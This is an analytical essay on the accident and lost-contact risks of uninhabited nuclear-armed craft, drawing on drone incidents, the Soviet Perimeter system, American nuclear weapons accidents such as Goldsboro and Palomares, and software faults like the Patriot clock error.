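Fern and colleagues define a lost link as the moment when an operator can no longer positively control the aircraft because the necessary data links have failed. The two links are the uplink, which carries commands to the aircraft, and the downlink, which sends back its position and condition. If only the downlink fails, operators can still command the aircraft but cannot see what it is doing, whereas if only the uplink fails, they can monitor it but cannot intervene when something goes wrong.

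Drones typically carry a stored flight path to follow if they lose contact. Fern and colleagues identified three procedures in use at the time from an MQ-9 Reaper flight manual, a military planning document and interviews with pilots. In one, the drone turned for home a minute after losing contact, in another it waited eight minutes before turning, and in the third it kept to its programmed mission route. The procedures varied widely between aircraft and missions, and in American civil airspace operators agreed them with the regulator case by case.

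If the program waits only one minute after losing the link before it acts, the bomber will abandon its patrol over interruptions that would soon have ended by themselves. But with a delay of eight minutes, an aircraft that has also lost its way can fly another 120 kilometres before the program tries to correct its course. With a delay of six hours, it can fly 5,400 kilometres, more than five times the distance from the circuit to the rival's coast.

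The designers also have to choose what the aircraft does when the delay ends. The table lists five options for the imagined bomber and how each fares on both halves of the always/never dilemma.

| Action after losing the link | Effect on "always" | Effect on "never" | Accident it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return home | Weakened, because a broken antenna can end the patrol | Strong, if navigation still works | A wrong turn towards the rival, or a crash near home with the bomb aboard |
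| Keep circling | Preserved while the fuel lasts | Good at first, then poor | The tanker cannot coordinate with the aircraft, which runs out of fuel and crashes |
| Disable the weapon | Lost for this patrol | Strongest against a nuclear explosion | A false alarm disarms a working deterrent, and the aircraft still has to come down somewhere |
| Ditch in the sea | Lost, along with the aircraft | Strong against an attack, weak against losing the weapon | A warhead lies on the seabed, where somebody else may find it |
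| Continue the mission | Strongest | Abandoned | A radio fault starts a nuclear attack |

Designers can combine entries in the table. The bomber might circle for two hours, lock its weapon and then fly home. The operators would have time to restore contact, and the bomb would be locked by the time the aircraft crossed its own coast. This sequence seems better for preventing accidents than any single entry.

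If an enemy has destroyed the government and its transmitters, contact will not return within two hours, and the bomber will lock its weapon in the situation for which the government built it. A state with submarines safely at sea can accept that, but a state that bought the aircraft because it doubted that anything else would survive has a strong reason to choose the last row of the table, or at least to make the delay long and leave the weapon unlocked. A hostile party might also interfere with the links, so designers cannot assume that every loss of contact has an innocent cause.

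A default that works as intended need not cause much trouble for other aircraft. Fern and colleagues had twelve retired air traffic controllers manage a simulated busy sector in southern California, with one drone among the airliners. In some runs the drone lost its link and followed one of the three procedures. In others it had the oil-pressure emergency or flew normally. Aircraft came too close to one another about 0.6 times per 17-minute run on average, with no significant difference between conditions. Twelve controllers are too few to rule out a modest effect. The drone also did exactly what its program specified, its operator talked to the controllers by voice, and they knew in advance what drones commonly do after losing contact. A foreign radar crew watching a nuclear bomber change course would have none of this help.

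### Aircraft that did not fly home

On 2 August 2010 the US Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, near its base at Patuxent River in Maryland. According to FlightGlobal (2010), operators lost contact about 75 minutes after take-off. The Fire Scout's program should have brought it back to base, but it veered north-west. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) quotes a Navy captain who said that it travelled 23 miles and entered restricted airspace. CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* cites a Navy spokesman who said that it was about 40 miles from Washington. The operators regained control by switching to another ground station.

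The Navy blamed a "software anomaly", restricted the aircraft's flights and wrote a software fix. The Register adds that the software error had combined with an action by the operator. If so, testing the software alone might not have revealed the problem, because it appeared only when the operator acted at a particular moment. The recovery also depended on a second station that could reach the aircraft. The imagined bomber, far out over the ocean, would need a second satellite route that did not share the fault of the first.

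The RQ-170 that came down in Iran in 2011 is a less clear case. The NATO-led force in Afghanistan said the stealth drone had been flying over the west of that country when its operators lost control (Martinez, 2011, *U.S. Drone on CIA Mission Before Crashing Into Iran*). Iran claimed to have brought it down. American officials doubted this because the drone's program should have flown it back to its base if the data link failed. Since it had not returned, they suspected a serious malfunction (Dawn, 2011). But a drone might also fail to return because somebody had misled its navigation, so its failure to return does not by itself show which explanation is right.

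Outside guesses about the drone's condition were no more accurate. Loren Thompson, an analyst and consultant to the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, expected the Iranians to have only "a pile of wreckage", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Drone that crashed in Iran may give away U.S. secrets*. Iran then showed what looked like a largely intact aircraft on television. The Christian Science Monitor's *US considered missions to destroy RQ-170 Sentinel drone lost in Iran* reports that the United States considered going in to destroy it. With a nuclear bomb aboard, the pressure to do so would be far greater, and the weapon's owner would be considering an attack on another country's territory because of its own technical fault.

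The third case involved a weapon. On 13 September 2009 an American MQ-9 Reaper was flying a combat mission over Afghanistan when, in the words of the U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*, "positive control of the aircraft was lost", here meaning that nobody could steer it. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010), the Reaper was armed and heading for Tajikistan, and repeated attempts to regain control failed. As a last resort, the Air Force sent an F-15E fighter, which hit the drone's engine with a missile. At the last minute the controller regained the link and steered the damaged Reaper into a remote mountainside.

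This was partly a success, because people noticed the fault in time and kept an armed aircraft out of a neighbouring state. They could do so because a fighter was available at Bagram, an American base in the same country. On a patrol near a rival's coast, the nearest fighters might well belong to the rival. Even if a friendly fighter were available, its pilot would be firing at an aircraft carrying a nuclear bomb and relying on the warhead's safety devices to prevent a nuclear explosion.

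Sometimes the owner never learns what happened. A Predator carrying a Hellfire missile lost contact over Afghanistan in April 2009, did not return to base and crashed, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release MQ-1 accident report* (2009). Another Predator lost its link in September 2017. Investigators could not establish why, and the U.S. Air Force had not found the wreckage when the investigation ended.

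These cases became known because something went wrong, and presumably many other aircraft that lost their links flew home uneventfully, so the cases do not show how often a return program fails. They show that such a program protects best when the fault is confined to the radio. An electrical failure could disable both the radio and the flight computer, leaving the aircraft without a link and unable to run the return program.

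### The same problem under water

For a submersible, being out of contact is nearly normal, because seawater conducts electricity and so absorbs radio waves. The wave's electric field drives currents of dissolved salt, which turn the wave's energy into heat. The wave weakens by the same proportion with every metre, and physicists call the distance over which it falls to about 37% of its strength the skin depth. In ordinary seawater, the skin depth in metres is roughly 250 divided by the square root of the frequency in hertz.

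At one megahertz, in the range of AM radio, that gives 25 centimetres. Navies reach submarines just below the surface at around 20 kilohertz, where it is just under two metres. At 80 hertz it is about 28 metres, so a signal has about 3% of its surface strength 100 metres down, and a sensitive receiver can pick it up. At 1,000 metres, Poseidon's reported maximum depth, almost none of the signal is left. Frequencies this low also need transmitting antennas tens of kilometres long and take minutes to carry a few letters. The submersible cannot reply on them.

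Sound travels much better than radio under water, but Horowitz and colleagues note that undersea communication generally has a short range and a low data rate. Reaching further or sending more data requires relays on the surface or in the air. The captain of a crewed submarine can decide to come up, raise an antenna and find out what has happened. A nuclear torpedo would do so only if its designers had programmed it to, and coming up would slow it down and might expose it.

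Poseidon is also slow compared with a missile. *Killing KANYON*, Sutton's study of how NATO might counter the weapon, cites reports of 70 knots (nautical miles an hour). Horowitz and colleagues use this speed to estimate how long Poseidon would take to reach New York by the most direct route. At 70 knots, covering 2,900 nautical miles takes about 41 hours.

However, their distances are probably in statute miles, because they put Bermuda 750 miles from New York, and the actual distance is about 760 statute miles, or 660 nautical miles. A statute mile is about 13% shorter than a nautical mile, so the correction shortens each trip. The table gives both readings and adds the times at the Pentagon's lower speed estimate of 56 knots.

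| Launched from | Miles to New York | Published time at 70 knots | Time at 70 knots if the miles are statute | The same at 56 knots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark Strait | 2,900 | 41 hours | 36 hours | 45 hours |
| Bear Island, Barents Sea | 4,000 | 57 hours | 50 hours | 62 hours |
| Near Bermuda | 750 | 10.5 hours | 9.3 hours | 12 hours |

The correction makes little difference to the danger. Suppose Russia launches a Poseidon at New York from near Bear Island at noon on Monday, during a war, and the two sides agree on a ceasefire at noon on Tuesday. On the published figures, the torpedo arrives at 9 p.m. on Wednesday, 33 hours after the ceasefire. On the corrected ones, it arrives at about 2 p.m. on Wednesday, still about 26 hours after the ceasefire.

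If Russia cannot recall the weapon, its government can warn the Americans or say nothing. To warn them, it would have to admit, in the first hours of a fragile truce, that a nuclear attack on New York was under way, and the warning might not save the city. Sutton thinks defenders would have to lay sensors and armed mines across the torpedo's path, because their weapons would probably be too slow to catch it from behind. Much of the equipment he describes had only been proposed. If the Russian government said nothing, the Americans would probably see the explosion as a betrayal.

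An intercontinental missile cannot be called back either, but it arrives in about half an hour, and hardly anyone could negotiate a ceasefire in that time. Poseidon travels at the pace of a ship, so a ceasefire could be agreed while the weapon is still on its way and cannot be stopped. If it had a working recall, the long journey would give a safety margin that no missile offers after a mistaken launch, because an error discovered on the first day could be corrected by a signal on the second. Horowitz and colleagues point out that launching closer to the target would shorten the delay but bring the submarine nearer to American defences.

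It isn't publicly known whether Poseidon can be recalled. Its designers could adapt the old bomber rule and have the torpedo rise at set points, listen for a confirming signal and shut down if none came. But Russia presents the weapon as a guarantee of retaliation, and under that rule it would shut down if an American attack had destroyed the transmitters. Horowitz and colleagues add that a recall function can fail and can create new risks, since conditions at sea might affect it unexpectedly. Being unable to recall the torpedo could restart a war, though, which is worse than losing an attack to a mistaken recall.

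### Perimeter, a default for a whole arsenal

The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, was meant for a situation in which its missile forces lost contact with Moscow. If the system's sensors registered a nuclear explosion and no order to halt came in time, it would give launch authority to duty officers in a bunker. According to Horowitz and colleagues, the officers would then launch small rockets that would fly over the country and transmit launch codes to the missile silos.

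Leaders switch the system on at the start, and people in the bunker act at the end. In between, a machine determines whether a nuclear weapon has exploded and whether anyone in command has objected, and who holds the authority to launch depends on the results. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) describes three officers in the bunker and calls the system semiautomated.

Accounts differ on what the system would do if it received nothing from the General Staff. In the version described by Valery Yarynich, one of the system's developers, it would shut down if the line to the General Staff stayed open and no further sign of attack appeared, on the assumption that living officials could give the order themselves. Authority would move to the bunker only if the line was dead. An earthquake that fooled the sensors would therefore do nothing as long as the telephones worked,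 whereas in the version with the halt order it would start a countdown that somebody had to stop.

The accounts disagree more sharply about whether any humans remained at the end. The main evidence is interviews with retired Soviet officials, compiled for the Pentagon in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995). The National Security Archive made them public in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009). Viktor Surikov, a missile designer interviewed in 1993, said that he and his staff had designed a fully automatic trigger. If the leadership was dead or unable to communicate, seismic, light and radiation sensors would launch the command rockets. Two senior officials approved the design, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, then chief of the General Staff, rejected it on the advice of General Varfolomei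 Korobushin. Surikov said the trigger "was never realized".

Yet Korobushin, the general who supposedly stopped the automatic trigger, had told the interviewers months earlier that such a system existed. Another official, Vitalii Kataev, said it had been operational by the early 1980s but that people had to activate it. A third, General Andrian Danilevich, said the leadership had considered automatic triggers and found them too dangerous. The record of Surikov's interview is also based on the interviewer's notes, and there is no transcript to check it against.

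The most likely explanation is that the Soviet Union built the rockets and the bunker but refused to connect the sensors directly to them. Surikov's words fit this reading, since he said it was the trigger mechanism that had never been realised. Horowitz and colleagues also suspect that some of the denials may refer only to a fully automatic version. Most accounts include the duty officers, so even a government frightened enough to build Perimeter apparently still wanted people at the last step.

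According to former Soviet officers, Perimeter was meant to calm the Soviet leaders themselves. A leader facing an ambiguous warning of attack might feel compelled to launch his missiles before they were destroyed. If he knew that retaliation would follow even after his death, he could wait to see whether the warning was false. This is also the best argument for an uninhabited bomber that continues its mission after losing contact, because a government that trusted such an aircraft would have less reason to act in haste.

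The comparison fails because Perimeter needed more than silence from the General Staff. A leader also had to switch it on, and its sensors had to register an explosion. A bomber that attacks whenever it loses its link needs only silence, which a broken antenna can cause. Designers could add a sensor for nuclear flashes, but an aircraft thousands of kilometres from its capital could not detect the ground shaking there. Britain relies on human judgment instead of sensors. Its missile submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister for use if the state has been destroyed, and the captain has to judge whether that has happened. An uninhabited craft has nobody aboard to open a letter or make that judgment. The final decision would have to come from people over the same link that had just failed, or from the craft's program.

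## Checking for mechanical and electrical failure

A stored plan for losing contact helps only if the engine, wiring and flight computer still work. If they fail on a craft carrying a nuclear weapon, four different things can happen, which news reports of "nuclear accidents" often fail to distinguish. They range from the loss of the craft, which happens every year in military aviation, to an accidental nuclear detonation, which has never happened with an American weapon.

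| Outcome | Hardware faults that can lead to it | American example |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the craft | Engine, fuel or structural failure, fire, collision | A B-47 bomber vanished over the Mediterranean in 1956 with two bomb cores aboard |
| Spread of radioactive material | An impact or fire that burns or sets off the explosive around the core | Palomares, 1966 |
| Unintended release or launch | A faulty bomb rack, stray current in a release or ignition circuit, break-up in flight | A B-47 dropped a bomb on South Carolina in 1958 |
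| Nuclear detonation | A fault that completes the whole arming and firing sequence | None |

The second and fourth outcomes need different faults because of how a nuclear weapon works. Conventional high explosive surrounds a core of plutonium or uranium. In an attack, detonators set off the explosive in many places almost simultaneously, which squeezes the core evenly. If a crash or fire sets off the explosive in one place, the core normally breaks up and scatters. Engineers call a design one-point safe if such an accident produces no nuclear yield, and Wellerstein (2013) notes in *The final switch* that some early American designs were not. A fire can therefore contaminate the surrounding area without any electrical fault, but a one-point-safe weapon will produce a nuclear explosion only if its firing system works.

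### The American list of 32 accidents

The fullest official record of nuclear weapons accidents comes from crewed forces. In 1981 the Pentagon released summaries of 32 accidents involving American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, and the Center for Defense Information's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981) reprints them with critical comments. Aircraft were involved in 27 of the accidents. Conventional explosives from the weapons detonated in ten, but none of the 32 accidents caused even a partial nuclear explosion.

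This record is less reassuring than it looks, because a nuclear explosion was physically impossible in 16 of the 32 accidents. Early bomber crews usually carried the core separately from the bomb or left it behind. In those 16 accidents, the core was missing or stored separately, or only weapon components were present. Only the other 16 could show how complete weapons behave in accidents, and the Pentagon described one of those only as a classified event at sea.

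The Pentagon's list is also an unreliable record of unintended launches. The Center for Defense Information cites a Newsweek report that officials told President Kennedy of more than 60 accidents since the Second World War, including two mistaken launches of nuclear-tipped anti-aircraft missiles. Neither launch is on the list. Kahn (2022) writes in *Mending the “Broken Arrow”* that details of hundreds more accidents have come out since the Cold War.

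In 1978, the US Navy classified nuclear weapons accidents by their possible consequences. A Broken Arrow was an accident such as a fire, a lost weapon or radioactive contamination. A Nucflash was an accidental or unauthorised incident involving a possible detonation that could create a risk of nuclear war with the Soviet Union. The same mechanical or electrical fault could cause either, depending on where the craft was at the time.

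### Goldsboro, 1961

Shortly after midnight on 24 January 1961, a B-52 was refuelling over the Atlantic when the tanker's crew saw fuel leaking from the bomber's right wing. The B-52 was on airborne alert, the American practice of keeping some armed bombers in the air at all times. Sandia, the laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, reconstructed the flight in *Accident Report of B52G Aircraft Crash Near Seymour Johnson Air Force Base* (1961).

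The pilot reported he had full control, and his base told him to burn off fuel over the sea. Then the leak became a rupture, and the aircraft lost nearly 17 tonnes of fuel in two minutes. The pilot flew inland and was practising a landing at about 3,000 metres when part of the wing apparently came off. Five of the eight men aboard survived. They said that when they jumped, both hydrogen bombs were still in place with every switch on safe.

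Each bomb was a Mark 39 with a yield of about four megatons. To use one, a crew member would turn a cockpit control that sent a 28-volt signal to an arm/safe switch inside the bomb, and pull a lanyard to remove its safing pins. As the bomb fell away, rods would slide out of its case and start a pulse generator. Batteries, a timer and pressure switches would then operate in turn until the bomb struck the ground. In the accident, the twisting fuselage pulled the lanyards.

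| Device | What normally operates it | First bomb | Second bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safing pins | A crew member's pull on the lanyard | Came out in the break-up | Came out in the break-up |
| Low-voltage battery | The pulse generator, as the bomb leaves the aircraft | Fired | Fired |
| Timer | The same release | Ran to the end | Stopped on impact after 12 to 15 seconds |
| Parachute | The same release | Opened | Did not open |
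| High-voltage battery | The timer | Fired | Did not fire |
| Impact switch | Hitting the ground | Sent the firing signal | Had no high-voltage power to use |
| Arm/safe switch | The 28-volt signal from the cockpit | Stayed on safe | Pointer showed "arm", but the contacts never closed |

The first bomb came to rest upright in a field with its parachute in the trees. The second buried itself, and the Air Force never recovered a part of it that contained uranium. The 1961 investigators concluded from the positions of the parts that the second bomb's conventional explosive had not gone off, but a 1987 Sandia review, which Wellerstein quotes, says that it had.

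The bigger dispute is over how close the first bomb came to exploding. The 1961 report said that the safety features of both bombs "behaved in a normal manner". Eight years later another Sandia scientist, Parker Jones, wrote that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a major catastrophe. The Christian Science Monitor's *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded in North Carolina* quotes his judgement that the bomb "did not possess adequate safety for the airborne alert role". Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, told officials in 1963 that only "the failure of two wires to cross" had prevented a nuclear explosion.

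These accounts largely agree on the facts. The timer and batteries were there to detect that the bomb had left its aircraft, which it had, so it is misleading to say that five of the six safety devices had failed, as the former Pentagon adviser Daniel Ellsberg does. The aircraft's break-up in flight met all their conditions at once, leaving the bomb with one independent safeguard against such an event. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several safeguards together, so multiplying their separate chances of failing does not give the chance that they all fail.

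That safeguard was not especially reliable. In a Sandia film that Wellerstein describes, engineers say that the same kind of switch had operated inadvertently in about thirty other incidents. We can't calculate a probability from this, because the film doesn't give the number of switches in service. The cockpit control had burned, so investigators could not check it and instead inferred from the state of the bombs that it had been on safe. Jones's reading, that the bomb behaved as designed but the design relied too much on one switch, seems the better one.

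The last safeguard also depended on people, because it worked as long as nobody turned the control. On an uninhabited bomber, the arming signal would have to come through the onboard electronics, which would be breaking up with the rest of the craft.

### Palomares, Thule and the end of airborne alert

On 17 January 1966 a B-52 collided with its tanker while refuelling above the Spanish village of Palomares, and seven of the eleven men aboard the two aircraft died. One of the bomber's four hydrogen bombs landed almost intact and another sank in the Mediterranean. The conventional explosive in the other two detonated on impact and scattered plutonium over the fields. The United States shipped about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation home. It needed some 3,000 naval personnel and 33 ships to retrieve the sunken bomb from a depth of about 760 metres.

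Two years later, on 21 January 1968, fire broke out in the navigator's compartment of a B-52 near Thule, an American base in Greenland. The crew could not extinguish the fire and bailed out, and one of the seven died. The abandoned bomber turned around and crashed on the sea ice, where fire destroyed its four bombs. Clean-up teams removed about 6,700 cubic metres of contaminated ice, snow and water. Denmark, which owned Greenland and banned nuclear weapons there, protested strongly.

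None of the eight bombs produced a nuclear yield, but both accidents spread radioactive material in countries that had not chosen to go to war or prepare for one. Within days of the Thule crash, McNamara ordered nuclear weapons removed from the bombers on airborne alert. The Pentagon attributes the alert's end in 1968 to the accidents, the rising cost, and the arrival of intercontinental missiles that could survive an attack and respond quickly.

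An uncrewed nuclear patrol would bring back airborne alert. Longer flights would mean fewer take-offs and landings but more refuelling, which has a bad record. In the Pentagon's list, two B-52s collided with tankers, a third ran out of fuel before reaching one, and the B-47 that vanished in 1956 was descending through cloud to meet a tanker.

### Nyonoksa, 2019

A nuclear-powered craft can spread radioactive material even if its warhead is intact or absent. On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a Russian naval test range near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed five scientists and released radiation. Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, said the explosion was linked to a test of an isotope power source for a liquid-fuelled rocket engine.

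In October 2019 Thomas DiNanno, an American official, gave the United Nations a different explanation. He said that a nuclear reaction had occurred while Russia was recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile that had lain on the seabed since a failed test the year before. Outside experts disagreed about which weapon was involved, and the public evidence does not settle the question. Jeffrey Lewis suspected Burevestnik, while Michael Kofman, then at the Wilson Center, thought the explosion probably involved a different weapon.

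If DiNanno was right, the deaths came more than a year after the craft crashed. A reactor stays radioactive after it shuts down, and seawater slows neutrons, which makes a chain reaction easier to restart in some reactor designs. The operator must either recover the wreck despite these hazards or leave it where it is. After an earlier missile fell into the Barents Sea in November 2017, about two minutes into its flight, Russia sent three ships to recover the debris, including one equipped to handle radioactive material.

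### How later warheads resist an accident

American engineers developed a design approach called enhanced nuclear detonation safety in response to the accidents of the 1960s. Its three principles are isolation, incompatibility and inoperability.

Isolation means enclosing the parts that fire the detonators behind a barrier, so that lightning or a broken power cable cannot reach them. But in a real attack electricity has to get in, so the barrier needs a gate, which engineers call a strong link. Incompatibility means that the gate opens only for a signal that an accident is very unlikely to produce. At Goldsboro, 28 volts on the right wire would have been enough, whereas a modern strong link requires a particular pattern of pulses. Typically, one strong link responds to a coded signal of human intent, and a second responds to the physical conditions of a real flight, such as launch acceleration.

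Inoperability covers cases in which the barrier eventually fails, as it might in a long fire. Engineers build in a weak link, a part the weapon needs in order to fire. The weak link fails permanently at a temperature the barrier can still withstand, so the weapon stops working before stray current can get through. Some warheads also use insensitive high explosive, which is much harder to set off by impact or fire, making an accident like the one at Palomares less likely.

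Sensors that check for the conditions of flight have been in use for longer. In a history of weapon safety published by the National Security Archive (2022), former Sandia official William Stevens recalled that his colleagues had tactlessly presented such sensors to the military as "goofproofers". Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel. The sensors proved useful in December 1964, when a small rocket fired by accident in a Minuteman missile silo in South Dakota and knocked the section containing the warhead about 23 metres to the floor. The warhead did not arm because its safety devices had not sensed the right sequence of events.

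Flight sensors can protect a missile warhead better than a bomb on a bomber, crewed or not, because a short fall down a silo does not resemble a missile launch, while a bomb that tears loose from an aircraft at 3,000 metres falls much as it would in an attack. The bomb therefore relies more heavily on the signal of intent. A torpedo waiting on the seabed may pose a similar problem, since its sensors would have to distinguish an attack from weeks of lying still in the same cold, high-pressure water. How Russia protects the Poseidon warhead is not public.

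Two older safeguards rely on people aboard, so they would be hard to keep on an uninhabited craft. American bombers gained a "war-peace" switch in the cockpit, separate from the arming control, so that another crew member had to confirm the intent to release a bomb. Stevens also reports that the US Navy long insisted on a removable part for its shipboard weapons, which the local commander held until the decision to fire.

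### One in a billion, one in a million

The U.S. Department of Defense's handbook limits the chance of a premature nuclear detonation in normal conditions to one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. In abnormal conditions, such as crashes, fires, lightning strikes and bullets, the limit is one in a million per accident. Live Science's *What stops nuclear weapons from accidentally detonating?* quotes the same two figures from Philipp Bleek, a nuclear proliferation specialist at the Middlebury Institute.

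The limits go back to the late 1960s, when, according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), a review capped the risk at one in a million a year for an arsenal of ten thousand weapons or more. Divided equally among ten thousand weapons, that cap allows each one a risk of one in ten billion a year, or one in a billion over ten years of service.

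Engineers design to these numbers but cannot measure them, because confirming a risk of one in a million per accident would take millions of accidents, and the American record includes at most 16 with complete weapons. They rely instead on analysis and on tests of individual parts, and earlier analysis was overconfident. In 1958 an officer told President Eisenhower in a briefing that the chance of an inadvertent detonation "approaches zero", less than three years before the Goldsboro accident. In the mid-1970s Sandia concluded that it could not calculate how unsafe a weapon was under some accident conditions.

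Old designs also stayed in service. In 1974 Sandia's managers called for seven air-delivered weapons to be retired or modified, and Stevens says the response was "mostly delaying actions". Sandia staff pressed their case by showing officials a board of weapon parts damaged by fire and crushing, and some of the officials were furious. Richard Cheney, then defence secretary, did not permanently stop the peacetime loading of one suspect weapon, the short-range attack missile, on alert bombers until the end of 1990. Stevens wrote that the risks cannot be eliminated or ever really known.

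These figures are all American. In 1963, McNamara thought the Soviets were probably spending less than the United States on preventing accidental launches. A state that builds its first uninhabited nuclear weapon in a hurry may well fit it with an older warhead, or a new one with fewer of these protections.

### How often large drones crash

The American armed forces classify an accident as Class A if it kills or permanently disables someone, destroys an aircraft or causes at least $2.5 million in damage. Air Force Times reports that in fiscal year 2023 the US Air Force had 2.91 Class A accidents per 100,000 flight hours with uncrewed aircraft and 1.18 with crewed ones, which makes the uncrewed rate about two and a half times as high.

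Drones have become somewhat safer over the long run. Their accident rate was 3.8 in about 2011, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and 3.58 in 2016. It then fell further before rising in 2023 to its highest level since 2016. The rate for crewed aircraft spiked at 1.34 in 2020, fell, and then rose again to 1.18 in 2023.

More recent totals combine the two kinds of aircraft. The Associated Press's *Data shows a spike in military aircraft accidents in 2024* (2025) found that the Class A rate across the American military was 55% higher in budget year 2024 than four years earlier. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents* (2026) reports that the Air Force then had fewer Class A accidents in 2025 than in any other year of the past decade. It had only 11 in 2026 up to late May, its lowest rate of the decade, although the war in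 Iran had contributed to the loss of 14 aircraft. The Naval Safety Command (2026) puts the Navy's rate at 1.60 for 2025 and 1.57 for the period to mid-February 2026, both above its ten-year average of 1.32.

The missing crew does not explain the whole gap between drones and crewed aircraft. Most of the Air Force's large drones have been Predators and Reapers, which have one engine and were bought partly because the Air Force could accept losing them. The crewed figure includes transports with two or four engines. Around 2011 the F-16, a crewed fighter with one engine, had a higher rate than the drones. An uncrewed bomber with several engines and spare systems could well do better than a Reaper, but nobody has flown one long enough to know.

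### What crews have caught and what they have caused

When an aircraft was failing, crews helped most by choosing where it and its bomb came down. In February 1958, a B-47 carrying a nuclear bomb collided with a fighter near Savannah, Georgia. The crew tried three times to land but could not slow down enough to do so safely, so they dropped the bomb into the sea and then landed. In March 1961, after a B-52 ran out of fuel over California, its commander stayed aboard until it had descended to about 1,200 metres so that he could steer it away from a populated area. Crews jettisoned weapons in four of the 32 accidents on the Pentagon's list. Remote operators could also make such choices, but only while their link to the aircraft worked.

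Having a crew aboard also caused accidents that an uninhabited craft would avoid. The B-52 over California ran short of fuel because its cabin lost pressure, which forced the crew to descend to an altitude where the engines burned more. An uninhabited bomber would not have needed cabin pressure, nor would it have had the navigator's compartment that caught fire near Thule. In May 1957 a bomb fell out of a B-36 near Albuquerque while someone was removing its locking pin, which procedure required before landing so that the crew could drop the bomb in an emergency.

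After the accidental drop on South Carolina in 1958, the Air Force ordered crews to lock their bombs in. According to the Center for Defense Information, this made accidental drops less likely but crashes more dangerous. The designers of an uninhabited bomber would face the same trade-off and would have to settle it before take-off. A lock also can't keep a bomb aboard if the structure around it breaks. This happened at Goldsboro, where investigators found the second bomb's rack with its locking pins in place and a large piece of the aircraft still attached.

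An uninhabited craft still needs ground crews, who matter as much as aircrews. In September 1980 a repairman at a missile silo near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a wrench socket, which punctured a fuel tank. Eight and a half hours later the fuel exploded, killing one man and throwing the warhead about 180 metres. In 2007 the Air Force mistakenly moved six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana, where they sat unguarded for hours. A 1959 Sandia safety study favoured a "wooden" bomb, sealed so that people would have little reason to handle it.

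### Wear that nobody inspects

In December 2024, a Reaper drone's propeller came off over the Mediterranean, and the drone lost all thrust and crashed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Lost $13M Drone in Mediterranean After Propeller Fell Off* (2025) reports that investigators suspected a retaining ring, and that rings of this type had a "history of excessive wear and failure". According to *A $13 Million Military Drone Was Lost in the Mediterranean Sea* (2025), the aircraft was about halfway to the 3,000 flight hours at which mechanics would have replaced the part. The investigators could not prove the cause because nobody could recover the wreckage.

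A pilot aboard could not have reattached the propeller. If the ring failed at about 1,500 hours, a 72-hour patrol would account for less than 5% of its life. For aircraft that return every few days, the risk from wear depends mainly on how well mechanics inspect them between flights. A fault that appears and grows in the air is a more serious worry. At Goldsboro, people in another aircraft noticed the leak. A tanker crew could still notice a leak on an uncrewed bomber while refuelling it, but nobody would be there to do so if the tanker were uncrewed too.

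Weapons that do not return are harder to check. Étienne Marcuz, a French defence analyst, points out that Burevestnik's oils and other fluids limit its range, even if its reactor could run for much longer. Long flights would probably also corrode the reactor core and add radioactive particles to the exhaust. A Poseidon on the seabed or a warhead in orbit might wait for months while seals aged and connectors corroded, and its owners could monitor its condition only through its sensors. The US Air Force disclosed 125 accidents at the sites of its land-based Titan II missiles between 1975 and 1979, and the Center for Defense Information blamed ageing seals for a growing number of leaks. Crews at those sites could at least find and repair leaks, though some died doing so.

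### A valid order sent by mistake

A modern American bomb in a crash like the one at Goldsboro would very probably not explode. The crash might still contaminate the ground, even if the warhead used insensitive explosive, and it could do serious diplomatic damage. But a nuclear yield would require several barriers to fail, and engineers designed those barriers to fail independently.

The one-in-a-billion limit applies only before the weapon receives its enabling and arming signals. Once the correct signals arrive, the strong links are supposed to open, regardless of who sent the signals or why. Stray current is very unlikely to produce the right pattern. But a failed part can also put false information into a sound system, as a faulty computer chip did in 1980 when American warning displays showed a Soviet attack that was not happening. If officials believed such a warning and sent a genuine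 order, or if a craft that stored its own codes misread its situation and used them, the warhead would receive the correct signals. The bomb would then fall from an undamaged aircraft, and its flight sensors would detect the same conditions as in an intended attack.

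## Checking for software failure

A program can send a warhead the correct signals for a bad reason even when no part has broken. Software does not wear out, and given the same inputs and starting state, it does the same thing every time. A fault is therefore present from the start but does harm only in particular circumstances. In those circumstances, pilots can often see that their instruments make no sense, but on an uninhabited craft the faulty program may be the only means of detecting the problem.

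### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot battery, a radar with interceptor missiles, was guarding the air base there but did not fire at the Scud. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, traced the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

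The computer counted time in whole tenths of a second. To predict where a missile would be at the next radar pulse, it had to convert that count to seconds by multiplying by one tenth. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, and the computer's 24-bit registers cut off the endless digits. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, calculated that the stored value was too small by one part in 2^20, or 1,048,576. After 100 hours the clock had counted 3.6 million tenths, or 360,000 seconds, so the computer's figure was too low by 360,000 ÷ 1,048,576, about 0.34 seconds.

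The radar searched for the Scud only inside a "range gate", the patch of sky where the software predicted it would be. As the clock error grew, the gate shifted away from the target.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
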